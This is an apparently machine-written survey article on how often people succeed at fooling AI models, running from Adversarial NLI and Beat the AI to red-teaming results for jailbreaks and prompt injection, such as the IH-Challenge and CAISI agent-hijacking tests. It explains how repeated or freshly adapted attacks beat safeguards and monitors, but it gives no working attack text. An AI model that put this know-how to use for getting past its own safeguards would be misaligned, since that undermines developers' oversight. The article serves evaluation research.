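# When human-written adversarial examples stop working against stronger models

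## What a human adversary's hit rate measures

In AI research, a human adversary is a person who writes inputs meant to make a model fail. The target model is the model they attack, and an adversarial example is an input that someone writes or chooses to make it fail. The hit rate is the share of a person's attempts that succeed. Since about 2019, researchers have organised this work on a large scale, at first with crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, usually without special training) and later with experts and prize competitions.

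Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. A person writes, "I would happily see it again if someone else paid for the ticket and the therapy." The model labels this positive, but almost any reader would call it negative, so it counts as a hit. If the person had written "The seats were blue" and insisted that this was negative, a different label from the model would not show that the model was wrong. A second reader therefore usually checks the person's label.

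For chat assistants and agents, failure more often means doing something forbidden than getting an answer wrong. Developers use refusal training, filters and monitors to keep a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's, such as text hidden in an email the model reads. Red-teaming is attacking a system in these ways on behalf of its owner or an evaluator, to find its failures before real attackers do.

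The preface to *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (Bartolo, Kirk and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for collecting such failures: they show how good current models really are, and they provide training data aimed at the models' weak points. Dynamic adversarial data collection does both in rounds. People try to fool a live model, researchers retrain it on what the people wrote, and the people try again. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, a public platform for this, because models with excellent benchmark scores still failed on simple examples. They expected people to fool stronger models less often, so that the error rate itself could measure progress. Whether the rate can do so depends on what goes into it.

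### The measures

Benchmark builders usually measure the verified model error rate, which is the share of written examples that the model gets wrong and that other people confirm are correctly labelled. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports both this rate and the unverified rate, which counts every disagreement between writer and model, including those where the writer was wrong.

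The attack success rate that red-teamers report means little without its unit. A rate per attempt counts every input sent. A rate per submission counts only the entries that people chose to hand in, perhaps after many private tries. A rate per scenario counts test situations or assignments, however many attempts each one took. A rate within *k* attempts is the share of targets that are successfully attacked at least once in *k* tries.

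*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports results in two of these units for the same attacks. The researchers paid 127 remote workers in the United States to try to make a model break its higher-priority instructions, for example by revealing a PIN it had been told to keep secret. The workers attacked the original GPT-5-Mini, a version retrained to resist such attacks, and the retrained version with a monitor that checked its answers. The last column below comes from dividing the published figures.

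| Target | Attempts per assignment | Success per assignment | Success per attempt | Attempts spent per successful assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.84 | 36.2% | 1.5% | about 91 |
| Retrained version | 52.39 | 11.7% | 0.4% | about 448 |
| Retrained version with monitor | 43.08 | 7.1% | 0.2% | about 607 |

The success rate against the original model could accurately be reported as 36% or 1.5%, depending on how it is calculated. The per-assignment rate also understates how much harder the retrained model was to beat. That rate fell to about a third of its earlier value, but people also made more attempts before they stopped, so the effort per success grew roughly fivefold.

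That last column is a rough form of the two remaining measures, time per success and cost per success, which divide all the hours or money spent, including on failures, by the number of hits. Cost per example is different. Kiela and colleagues put ordinary language-inference examples at $0.50 to $0.64 each, with checking, and adversarially collected ones at about $1.00. They expected the adversarial cost to rise as models improved, because not every attempt fools the model.

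### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, a person needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get one hit. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a tester earns $30 an hour and makes 20 attempts an hour, each attempt costs $1.50. At *p* = 20%, a hit takes 5 attempts on average, which is 15 minutes and $7.50. At 2% it takes 50 attempts, 2.5 hours and $75, and at 0.2% it takes 500 attempts, 25 hours and $750. On a chart of hit rates, the drop from 2% to 0.2% is barely visible beside the drop from 20% to 2%, but each makes a hit ten times as expensive. More attempts can make up for much of the lower hit rate against a better model. Ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one hit at 20%, but only an 18%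 chance at 2%. With a hundred attempts at 2%, the chance rises to 87%.

Real data depart a lot from the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark of strong prompt injections, attacks on that 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts, which is close to the reported rate, but 99% within a hundred, which is far too high.

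The reason is that *p* differs from target to target. Suppose half the targets break on 40% of tries and the other half never break. The average success rate on one try is 20%, but ten tries break only about half the targets, not the 89% that the formula gives for *p* = 20%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of *p* across harmful requests with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Under this model, when the number of tries *N* is large, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α), far more slowly than (1 − *p*)^*N*. As a result, the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of tries. In one of the paper's tests against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that trailed a rival on the first try had overtaken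 it by the fifteenth.

People add a complication of their own, since they learn from failed attempts (which raises *p* as they go) and they get bored.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if the true hit rate were 1%, 299 independent attempts would all fail less than 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, 6,000 straight failures suggest a rate below about 0.05%. But that rate applies to attackers like the ones who failed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote of one such run that 6,000 failures are no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

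### Two senses of "stronger"

A stronger model can be more capable, meaning it does its tasks better, or more robust, meaning it withstands attacks better. The two are hard to tell apart in the film-review example, because fooling the model means getting it to do its task badly. They are easier to tell apart with jailbreaks and prompt injection, where a model can do its tasks well and still be vulnerable to attack.

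Guo and colleagues' retraining cut people's success per assignment by two thirds without making the model more capable. The retrained model scored 83% on a set of graduate-level science questions, the same as before, and 94% on a mathematics competition, against 93% before. Its win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, so by these measures it was about as capable as before, and possibly a little less. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reports a similar mismatch across companies. In a public competition with 13 target models, success rates differed sharply between models and did not track capability uniformly, so a more capable model does not necessarily have a lower hit rate.

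### Replayed attacks and fresh ones

A replay runs stored attacks on a newer model without adapting them. Replays are easy to run and repeat, but they can badly underestimate how vulnerable a model is to new attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes CAISI's tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a long-superseded model from October 2024, on simulated office work in which some of the data carried hidden instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for the same, unchanged model, using some of the tasks and holding back others for the test. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

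Part of the problem is that attacks enter the collection because they beat some earlier model, so the collection reflects that model's weak points. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, argued in a keynote at the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection that test sets gathered this way cannot serve as fixed benchmarks, partly because they can lower the scores of the systems most similar to the one people were attacking.

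A failed replay shows that the old attacks have stopped working. If a person fails while free to change approach, that is much better evidence that the model has become hard to beat, though only for that person and that amount of effort.

### What else moves a hit rate

A human adversary's hit rate depends partly on skill. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to fool models far more often than crowdworkers did. Practice can raise the rate during a study, and a limit on time or tries can lower it. Nie and colleagues capped the tries and raised the pay as their rounds got harder. They called a lower error rate a sign of a better model only "assuming constant annotator quality and context-difficulty", which is a large assumption.

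The structure of workers' pay matters as well as the amount. For each pairing of system and task type, Guo and colleagues set a bounty of $30 per assigned worker, usually $510 for 17 workers, and split it among those who succeeded. A lone winner on a hard pairing could take all of it. This rewards effort where hits are rare and gives workers a reason to keep their methods to themselves, but it also means the reward for a hit rises as the hit rate falls.

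The difficulty of the task can outweigh differences between models. In CAISI's tests of the 2024 model, five malicious tasks averaged 57% success on a single attempt, with some far higher and others far lower. Making 25 attempts at each task raised the average only to 80%. If every task had had a 57% success rate, the formula would have given nearly 100%.

The rule for counting a success can also change the hit rate, even when no one's behaviour changes. Kiela and colleagues list a verified error rate of 33.24% for a collection of 170,294 language-inference examples. All but about a thousand of these come from Nie and colleagues, who reported an overall figure of 9.52%. The extra thousand are too few to explain the difference, so the two percentages must use different counting rules or cover different portions of the data.

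### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which has no definite value until someone specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks pursue, and under what conditions the attacker works. In their view, a comparison is sound if it has both conceptual coherence, meaning that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each measured rate is a good estimate of its own probability.

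Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence comes from a study that reported 89% success for its own automated attack and 31% for a rival method. The study generated one output per harmful request with the rival method, but generated 392 with its own and selected the most promising one. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the extra tries alone could account for a gap that large. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

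Validity can fail even when the units match. If half of all attacks truly succeed against each of two systems, and a judge (a person or a model that decides whether an attack worked) is right 80% of the time on each, the measured rates can still be 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. The test requests may also be faulty. The team checked ten supposedly forbidden political requests from a widely cited evaluation against the policy in question and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule.

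They exempt red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure, since one confirmed hit shows that a failure is possible, however many attempts it took. Their own cases mostly involve automated attacks, where software can log every attempt. The first requirement is probably harder to meet for human adversaries, because the conditions then include who the people are, what they earn and when they give up. Comparing a crowdworker's rate from 2019 with an expert's from 2026 fails this standard, but the comparison by Guo and colleagues meets it fairly well, because it used the same pool of workers, bounty scheme and task types for all three targets.

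Developers make such comparisons difficult by reporting results in different ways. VentureBeat found in 2026 that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 on other tests, while OpenAI gave a single score. Results at different numbers of attempts can still show which model is more robust if attacks succeed less often against the model that faced more attempts, because extra attempts can only raise the success rate. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that, on one prompt-injection benchmark, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while fifteen attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time. Opus 5 was therefore more robust on that benchmark.

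## Adversarial NLI: three rounds against improving models

In 2019 Nie and colleagues had crowdworkers try to fool three successively stronger models and measured how often the workers succeeded. The task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a passage, called the context, and labels a statement about it, called the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely correct given the context, contradiction if it is definitely incorrect, and neutral otherwise.

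One context in the collection is a news item about a motorcyclist in a critical condition after hitting a lamppost. A worker asked to write a definitely correct statement wrote "The Lamppost was stationary," explaining that lampposts don't typically move. The model labeled the pair neutral, but two other people who read it agreed with the worker.

### How a round worked

Each worker received a context and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit them. The model classified the hypothesis immediately, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. Workers could therefore see when they had nearly fooled the model and build on that attempt. If the model was wrong, the worker wrote down why it might have failed and the job ended. If it was right, the worker tried again with the same context and label, up to a limit.

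Two other people then labelled each example that had fooled the model. If both agreed with the writer, the example counted as a verified error and the writer earned a bonus. If only one agreed, a third person broke the tie. For example, one writer meant "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" to contradict a passage that distinguishes melee weapons from ranged ones. The first verifier chose contradiction, the second chose neutral, and the third chose contradiction. When two verifiers agreed with each other but not with the writer, their label replaced the writer's and the example could be used only for training. The researchers discarded examples on which nobody agreed.

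After each round, Adversarial NLI trained a new model on the collected examples, including those that the old model had classified correctly. But the test sets contain only verified errors by the model that people were attacking at the time.

In round 1, the target was BERT-Large, a 2018 language model from Google that the researchers trained on two earlier NLI collections, SNLI and MNLI. For round 2, they switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same kind from Facebook, and added a fact-checking collection and the round 1 examples to its training data. Round 3 targeted RoBERTa again, with the round 2 examples added to its training data. The table gives their results. The share of apparent errors that survived verification is calculated from the two columns before it.

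| Round | Apparent errors | Verified errors | Share surviving | Tries per verified example, mean (median) | Seconds per verified example, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% | 3.4 (2) | 199 (125) |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% | 6.4 (4) | 355 (189) |
| 3, all texts | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% | 6.4 (4) | 284 (157) |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 47% | 7.4 (5) | 337 (190) |

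The verified model error rate more than halved between the first two rounds, then rose slightly in the third. On Wikipedia passages, the only kind of text used in all three rounds, it kept falling. At these rates, workers wrote about 5.5 hypotheses per verified error in round 1, 12.4 in round 2 and 14.5 for the Wikipedia texts in round 3. The published try counts are much lower, probably because they leave out the contexts on which workers ran out of tries. By either count, the number of hypotheses per error at least doubled, while the average time rose by about 70%.

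### What changed besides the model

The limit on tries rose from 5 in round 1 to 10 in later rounds, and this alone could have lowered the error rate. Suppose each try has a 40% chance of fooling the model on half the contexts and a 5% chance on the other half. Workers soon succeed on the easy contexts and move on, so they spend most of their tries on the hard ones. With a limit of 5, about 16.8% of all their hypotheses fool the model. With a limit of 10, about 13.3% fool the same model, because most of the extra tries go to the hard contexts.

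In rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues also trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points, and the software picked one at random as the target for each try. A worker who had found a quirk in one copy could not count on getting that copy again. This should also lower the rate at which workers fooled the model, and it has little to do with how capable each copy was.

Two other changes probably raised the error rate. Higher pay in later rounds gave people more reason to persist. Round 3 also added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides and some longer passages, most of them unlike the Wikipedia text in the earlier rounds. Estimated from the size of each part of the collection, the verified error rate was roughly 9% on the new kinds of text, compared with 6.92% on Wikipedia. The new texts therefore seem to explain the slight rise in round 3.

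The models did improve, though, as their results on each other's test sets show. BERT got every item in the round 1 test set wrong. RoBERTa got 54% right with no adversarial training, and 68.7% after training on the round 1 examples. Some of the first gain comes from selection, since almost any model other than the one under attack would get some of those items right. The second gain is harder to explain this way. On the round 2 test set, where guessing would give 33%, the round 2 target scored 19.3% and the round 3 target scored 44.3% after training on the round 2 examples.

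Old examples became much less effective when replayed against retrained models, but workers kept finding new ones, at a lower rate. Their examples also changed. In samples of 500 verified errors per round, the share involving numbers or dates fell from 38% in round 1 to far less by round 3, while the share that depended on word meaning rose from 13% to 27%. It is unclear how much of this shift came from workers adapting, because Wikipedia articles contain many dates and the round 3 texts had fewer.

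The test sets also support Bowman's warning that adversarial examples penalise the kind of model people were trying to fool when they wrote them. When trained on the same data, RoBERTa beat XLNet, another model of the period, on MNLI (91.0% to 89.6%) but lost to it on the round 3 test set (44.4% to 48.3%).

### Apparent hits and real ones

The share of apparent hits that passed verification fell from 62% in round 1 to 47% on the Wikipedia texts of round 3. This could have happened even if workers were no more careless than before.

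Suppose workers write 1,000 hypotheses and mislabel 50 of them. A good model classifies those 50 correctly, but because it disagrees with the writers' labels, all 50 look like model errors. If the model also makes 200 real errors, then 200 of the 250 apparent errors are real, or 80%. If a better model makes only 50 real errors, half of the apparent errors are real. With 5 real errors, the share falls to 5 out of 55, or 9%, even though the workers are just as careful. Without verification, even a perfect model would appear to fail 5% of the time.

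Checking removes most of the bad labels, but checkers make mistakes too. If they accept one in ten of the 50 mislabelled examples, the strongest of these three models has ten "verified" errors, of which only five are real. So better models require more careful checking. Years later, some of the exams that experts wrote for frontier models had the same problem, with wrong answers in the answer key.

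The published figures roughly fit this account. Apparent hits that failed verification fell by less than a third, from 11.4% of all examples in round 1 to 7.9% on the Wikipedia texts of round 3, while verified errors fell by 62%. Some of the unconfirmed hits were ambiguous rather than mislabeled, and a worker on a ninth try with a bonus at stake has some reason to write a borderline example.

Some borderline examples passed verification. In one story, a man answering a survey gave all the information he felt comfortable giving. A worker wrote that he gave "some of the information he felt comfortable sharing" and labelled this a contradiction. Both verifiers agreed, so the model's answer of entailment was counted as an error. In everyday speech "some" suggests "not all", but logically the model's answer is correct, because anyone who gave all of the information also gave some of it. A linguist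 who reviewed the samples flagged 3% to 4% of the examples in each round as ambiguous or debatable.

### Offensive messages, hate speech and questions about pictures

Three other studies of the period, all involving researchers at Facebook, used similar methods. The earliest, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), asked crowdworkers to write messages that they considered offensive but that a BERT-based filter would pass as safe. Workers could win up to five points, with two tries for each. The researchers retrained the filter on 1,000 new offensive messages after each round, and the workers' average score fell from 4.56 in round 1 to 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3.

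From round 2 on, a message had to get past both the original filter and the latest one. This was at most a minor confound, because less than 1% of messages in either round got past the latest filter but were caught by the original. Keeping the original filter also provided an unchanged model for comparison. About 74% of messages got past it in round 1, 76% in round 2 and 83% in round 3. The attackers did as well as before or better, so the steep drop in their scores came from the retrained filters. A later experiment with twenty rounds includes an unchanged model by design.

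Dinan and colleagues then retrained the filter once more and asked workers to continue a conversation, with the filter judging the reply without seeing what came before. The average score went back up to 2.89. Workers no longer had to write anything offensive on its face, because a remark such as "reading the menu doesnt count" is harmless alone but a jibe after someone says they love to read. (The published share of messages that got through in this round, 76.8%, would imply a score of about 4.7, so one of the two figures may be wrong. Both are well above round 3.) Three rounds of retraining had made the filter hard to beat on single messages, but much of that gain was lost when the offense depended on context.

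*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes a hate-speech dataset written by 20 trained annotators, who worked for up to four months at £16 an hour. In each of four rounds, they wrote about 10,000 entries, some hateful and some not, and tried to get a RoBERTa classifier to confuse the two. The classifier's error rate fell from 54.7% in round 1 to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three.

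Vidgen and colleagues point out that these figures probably understate the improvement, because the annotators became more skilled and their entries harder. In round 2 the annotators also received a list of known weak points from earlier research, and from round 3 they studied real hate sites for inspiration. On a separate set of diagnostic tests, the classifier's accuracy rose from 60% for the first version to 95% for the last, although the tests partly overlap with the list of weak points.

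The error rate stayed flat between rounds 3 and 4. The test sets suggest that this was because the model had more or less stopped improving, rather than because better attackers cancelled out a better model. On the round 4 test set, the round 3 classifier had an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 74.8, and the round 4 classifier had 76.0. On the round 3 test set, the round 4 classifier was slightly worse.

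The hate-speech rates do not cleanly measure how often people fooled a live model either, because half the entries in rounds 2 to 4 came from annotators who edited existing text just enough to reverse its correct label, without seeing the model's response. The people checking the original entries also agreed less about the labels over time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.82 in round 2 and 0.52 in round 4, probably because more of the hate was implicit, and people disagree more about implicit hate.

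*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reported a much higher rate for questions about images. In a single round, crowdworkers questioned the model that had won the field's main competition in 2020. They claimed to have fooled it with 43.71% of their 75,669 questions, and other people confirmed this for 37.69% of all the questions. So 86% of the claims were confirmed, a much larger share than in Adversarial NLI. The label-error calculation predicts a larger share when real errors are common, though different checking rules may account for part of the gap.

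Sheng and colleagues compared their model error rate of 37.69% with the overall rate of 9.52% in Adversarial NLI and concluded that fooling models is a lot easier with pictures. Their other measures show a much smaller gap. Workers needed an average of 5.25 tries and 226 seconds to find a confirmed error, against 5.7 tries and 283 seconds across the three NLI rounds. A rate of 37.69% should mean fewer than three questions per error, so the rate and the average number of tries must be based on different sets of questions. The tasks also differ, since an NLI model picks one of three labels and will sometimes be right by luck, while a question such as what brand of television is in the photo has many possible wrong answers. The study had only one round, so it cannot show whether the rate would have fallen against a better model.

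### How recent models score on the same test sets

The target models above, BERT and RoBERTa, had to be trained separately for each task and are long obsolete as measures of what AI can do. The Adversarial NLI test sets are still in use, although scores for new models are fairly scarce. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) attributes the scarcity to a shift of attention from inference datasets to broader reasoning benchmarks.

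*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) has the widest recent comparison, covering eight large language models and the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues released. The table gives the average accuracy over the three test sets.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (on a subset of the items) | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% |
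| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% |
| RoBERTa, trained on Adversarial NLI | 56.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4% |

The scores vary surprisingly widely, and some current models do no better than RoBERTa. But RoBERTa had trained on more than 160,000 examples from the same collection, whereas the newer models were given only a short instruction. Most of them also had to answer in one word with reasoning switched off, which must hold back a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Grok 4.7, the only one that reasoned before answering, came first. The comparison leaves out GPT-6, Claude and Gemini 4, so it is weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

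Round 3 is still hard for smaller models. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six open models from the Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 families on it. Their F1 scores, averaged over the three labels, ranged from 45.5 to 61.5 with no worked examples in the prompt, and from 50.4 to 66.8 with the best choice of examples. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that even Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model, did not exceed 70% on the development set for that round.

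Later rounds are also harder for models that the workers never wrote examples against. OLMo 3 32B scored 74% on round 1, 61% on round 2 and 57% on round 3, after correcting for its bias towards particular answers. RoBERTa's published scores were 74%, 49% and 44%. OLMo therefore matched RoBERTa on round 1, which was collected against BERT, and beat it by 12 points on round 2, which was collected against RoBERTa. This is roughly what we would expect if some of the difficulty of the round 2 examples was specific to RoBERTa.

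The newer models do not seem to have simply memorised the answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model and found the contexts, which come from Wikipedia, for more than 70% of the items from rounds 1 and 2. However, they found only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses. The models also seem to rely little on giveaways in the wording. When the researchers deleted every noun, the models that answered directly kept only 14% to 29% of their margin over guessing, compared with 36% to 72% on MNLI. RoBERTa's gains in 2019 are less convincing, because a version that never saw the contexts scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, only slightly below the 48.9% and 44.4% of the version that read them.

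The same eight models scored 93% to 100% on new inference items that were not designed to fool them. Two other models wrote most of those items, and the researchers kept only those whose intended label human readers agreed with, so the items were probably easy. Even so, the eight models scored at least 15 points lower on examples that crowdworkers wrote seven years ago to fool much weaker models.

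Part of that gap must come from bad labels. A test set built only from apparent model failures will contain a disproportionate number of them, and they make up a larger share of a model's measured errors as its real errors become rare. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 predictions by Llama 3.1 405B that were counted as errors on MNLI, and found some ambiguity in every one. Some labels in Adversarial NLI were correct when written but are now wrong. One development example states that the horror film *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old", and its label is entailment because the original came out in 1978, the remake in 2004, and the worker was writing in 2019. A model that rejects the statement in 2026 is correct but is marked wrong. Still, if about 4% of the test items are debatable, as in the samples the linguist checked, and Grok 4.7 was marked wrong on all of them, they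 would explain less than a fifth of its errors.

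## Twenty rounds with an unchanged model as control

Workers in Adversarial NLI fooled the model less often after the first round, but the limit on tries, the pay and some of the texts changed along with the model. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace et al., 2021) ran the same kind of task for 20 rounds, with three groups of crowdworkers and only ten paragraphs as contexts. One group wrote examples with no model to fool. As a control, the second tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout, while the third faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 examples per round, or about 11,000 in total and 1,100 per paragraph.

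The hit rate against the unchanged model stayed roughly level over the 20 rounds, while the rate against the retrained model fell.

### What the control rules out

The hit rate could fall because the workers got tired or the more skilled ones left, even if the model never improved. Either change would also lower the rate against an unchanged model, which can therefore serve as a control. Suppose the rate fell from 40% to 15% against a retrained model and from 40% to 30% against an unchanged one. Changes among the workers would then explain about 10 points of the fall, and the model's improvement would explain the other 15. In the actual experiment, the rate against the control hardly changed, so nearly all of the fall came from the retraining.

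This reasoning assumes that whatever happened to one group's workers also happened to the other's, which may not be quite true. People who keep failing against a hard model earn less and may give up sooner. Some projects also remove them. *DynaSent* (2020), a benchmark for judging whether a text is positive or negative, temporarily barred workers who consistently failed to fool the model. Under such a rule, a project excludes more of the weaker attackers as its model improves, so the hit rate of those who remain falls less than it otherwise would. A control group under the same rule would lose fewer people, so comparing the two groups would understate the model's improvement.

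The use of only ten paragraphs is a more serious limit. By the last round, the retrained model had learned from about a thousand labelled statements on each one, and it was probably hard to fool partly because it had learned those particular passages. Wallace and colleagues found that models trained on the adversarial examples did no better than others on outside test sets. So the experiment shows clearly that retraining made the model harder to fool on familiar paragraphs, but it is poor evidence that people would have had more trouble fooling it on a new one.

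### The same task against three different models

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) set workers the same task against three models of different strength, rather than retraining one model. In this reading comprehension task, a worker read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer in the text. The model then picked its own answer from the passage, and the worker won if the two answers had too few words in common. Workers earned $2 for a batch of up to five winning questions.

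The three target models were BiDAF, which predates BERT and was the weakest, BERT, and RoBERTa. All three were trained on SQuAD, a standard collection of questions that people wrote without trying to beat a model. The table's score on ordinary questions measures how closely a model's answers to SQuAD questions match the correct ones, word for word, with 100 as a perfect match. The last column multiplies the hit rate by the share of questions that at least one of three other people could answer. This column is an estimate because Bartolo and colleagues checked whether people could answer only the questions set aside for testing and tuning.

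| Target | Score on ordinary questions | Hit rate | Mean time per batch | Answerable by others | Estimated hit rate after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 9.2 minutes | 88% | 52% |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 12.0 minutes | 85% | 40% |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 11.4 minutes | 83% | 36% |

The hit rate fell as the models got stronger, even though no target had trained on the workers' questions. It fell much less than the models' shortfall from a perfect score on ordinary questions. From BiDAF to RoBERTa, that shortfall shrank by 72%, from 22.5 points to 6.4, while the hit rate fell by only 26%, or by about 30% after the check. People who were free to ask other kinds of questions could still beat RoBERTa nearly half the time.

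Workers wrote harder questions to fool stronger models. In a sample of SQuAD questions, 57% had an answer stated almost word for word in the passage, compared with 8% of the questions written against BiDAF. As the target model got stronger, workers relied more on outside knowledge and on combining several parts of the text. Other people's scores, measured in the same way as the models', also fell, from 78.5 on the questions written against BiDAF to 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa.

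Some of the hits depended on chance in a single training run. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data from a different random starting point and tested it on the questions the original had failed. The retrained BERT got 19% of them exactly right, RoBERTa 16% and BiDAF 12%. A hit rate measured against a single copy therefore modestly overstates how many weaknesses belong to that type of model.

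### What practice does to the rate

In both studies, workers could have become better at fooling models as they went along. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, tracked whether they themselves improved. All three had postgraduate training in linguistics and language processing. For a contest at the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection, they wrote 100 questions to fool a question-answering model that was strong for its time and stayed the same throughout.

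When one annotator worked alone, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from zero in the first session to 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three. The rise may reflect learning, but it rests on only 43 questions, about 11 per session. The annotators could also skip passages that looked hopeless and didn't record how many they skipped, so they may have become better at choosing passages as well as at writing questions. Sessions with two people showed no clear trend (57%, 60%, 58% and 62%), perhaps because the pairs kept changing. Romero Diaz and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few examples.

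Annotators working alone took 25 minutes and 37 seconds per hit. Pairs took 46 minutes of combined working time, and groups of three took an hour and 14 minutes. These times are far longer than in *Beat the AI*, where crowdworkers finished a whole batch in about 12 minutes, although the target model here was also newer and had trained on adversarial questions. Working together did not make the annotators more efficient, but they found it less tedious.

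They also noticed a scoring fault that affects other studies of this kind. The contest used the rule from *Beat the AI*, which counts the model as correct if its answer overlaps sufficiently with the person's. When asked what a film producer was working on, the model answered *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. The correct answer was a sequel to that film, but the two answers shared enough words for the software to mark the model correct. Before any outside check, the annotators judged that the software had missed 10 real hits among the 100 questions and counted two that were not real, which would make the hit rate 55% rather than the software's 47%.

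If practice can raise the rate this much, it is a little surprising that the rate stayed level against the unchanged model in the twenty-round experiment. Perhaps few crowdworkers stayed long enough to improve, or they improved but had already used up the easy ideas for those ten paragraphs. Either way, the comparison with the retrained model holds as long as both groups had similar practice. Without a control, practice can hide some of a model's improvement, as it probably did for the hate-speech classifier.

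### Whether the harder examples were worth their price

Examples that fool a model cost more to collect than ordinary ones, so they are worth collecting as training data only if a model learns more from them.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this with a randomised study that took seven months and cost about $50,000. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool the model BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions from the same pool of 10,000 short Wikipedia passages. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question that succeeded.

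The sizes of the resulting datasets imply that workers fooled BERT with about 27% of their questions and ELECTRA with about 35%. ELECTRA was easier to fool even though it had scored slightly higher than BERT on ordinary questions.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained several models on equal amounts of each kind of data. Training on adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial tests. On the questions that workers had written to beat RoBERTa in *Beat the AI*, a RoBERTa model got 21.9% exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. On 12 question-answering datasets from other sources, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. For BERT, it gave significantly better results on nine of the 12, and by more than ten percentage points on six of those. One of the few outside datasets where adversarial training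 often helped was DROP, whose makers had also kept only questions that a model got wrong.

To separate the effect of trying to fool a model from that of succeeding, the study also compared two training sets of equal size, written by the same workers about the same passages. One contained only questions that had fooled the model, and the other contained questions chosen at random, whether or not they had fooled it. The random selection usually produced the better model, both on the adversarial tests from *Beat the AI* and on the outside datasets. One likely reason is that questions with wrong or debatable answers are overrepresented among those that appear to fool the model, as they were in Adversarial NLI.

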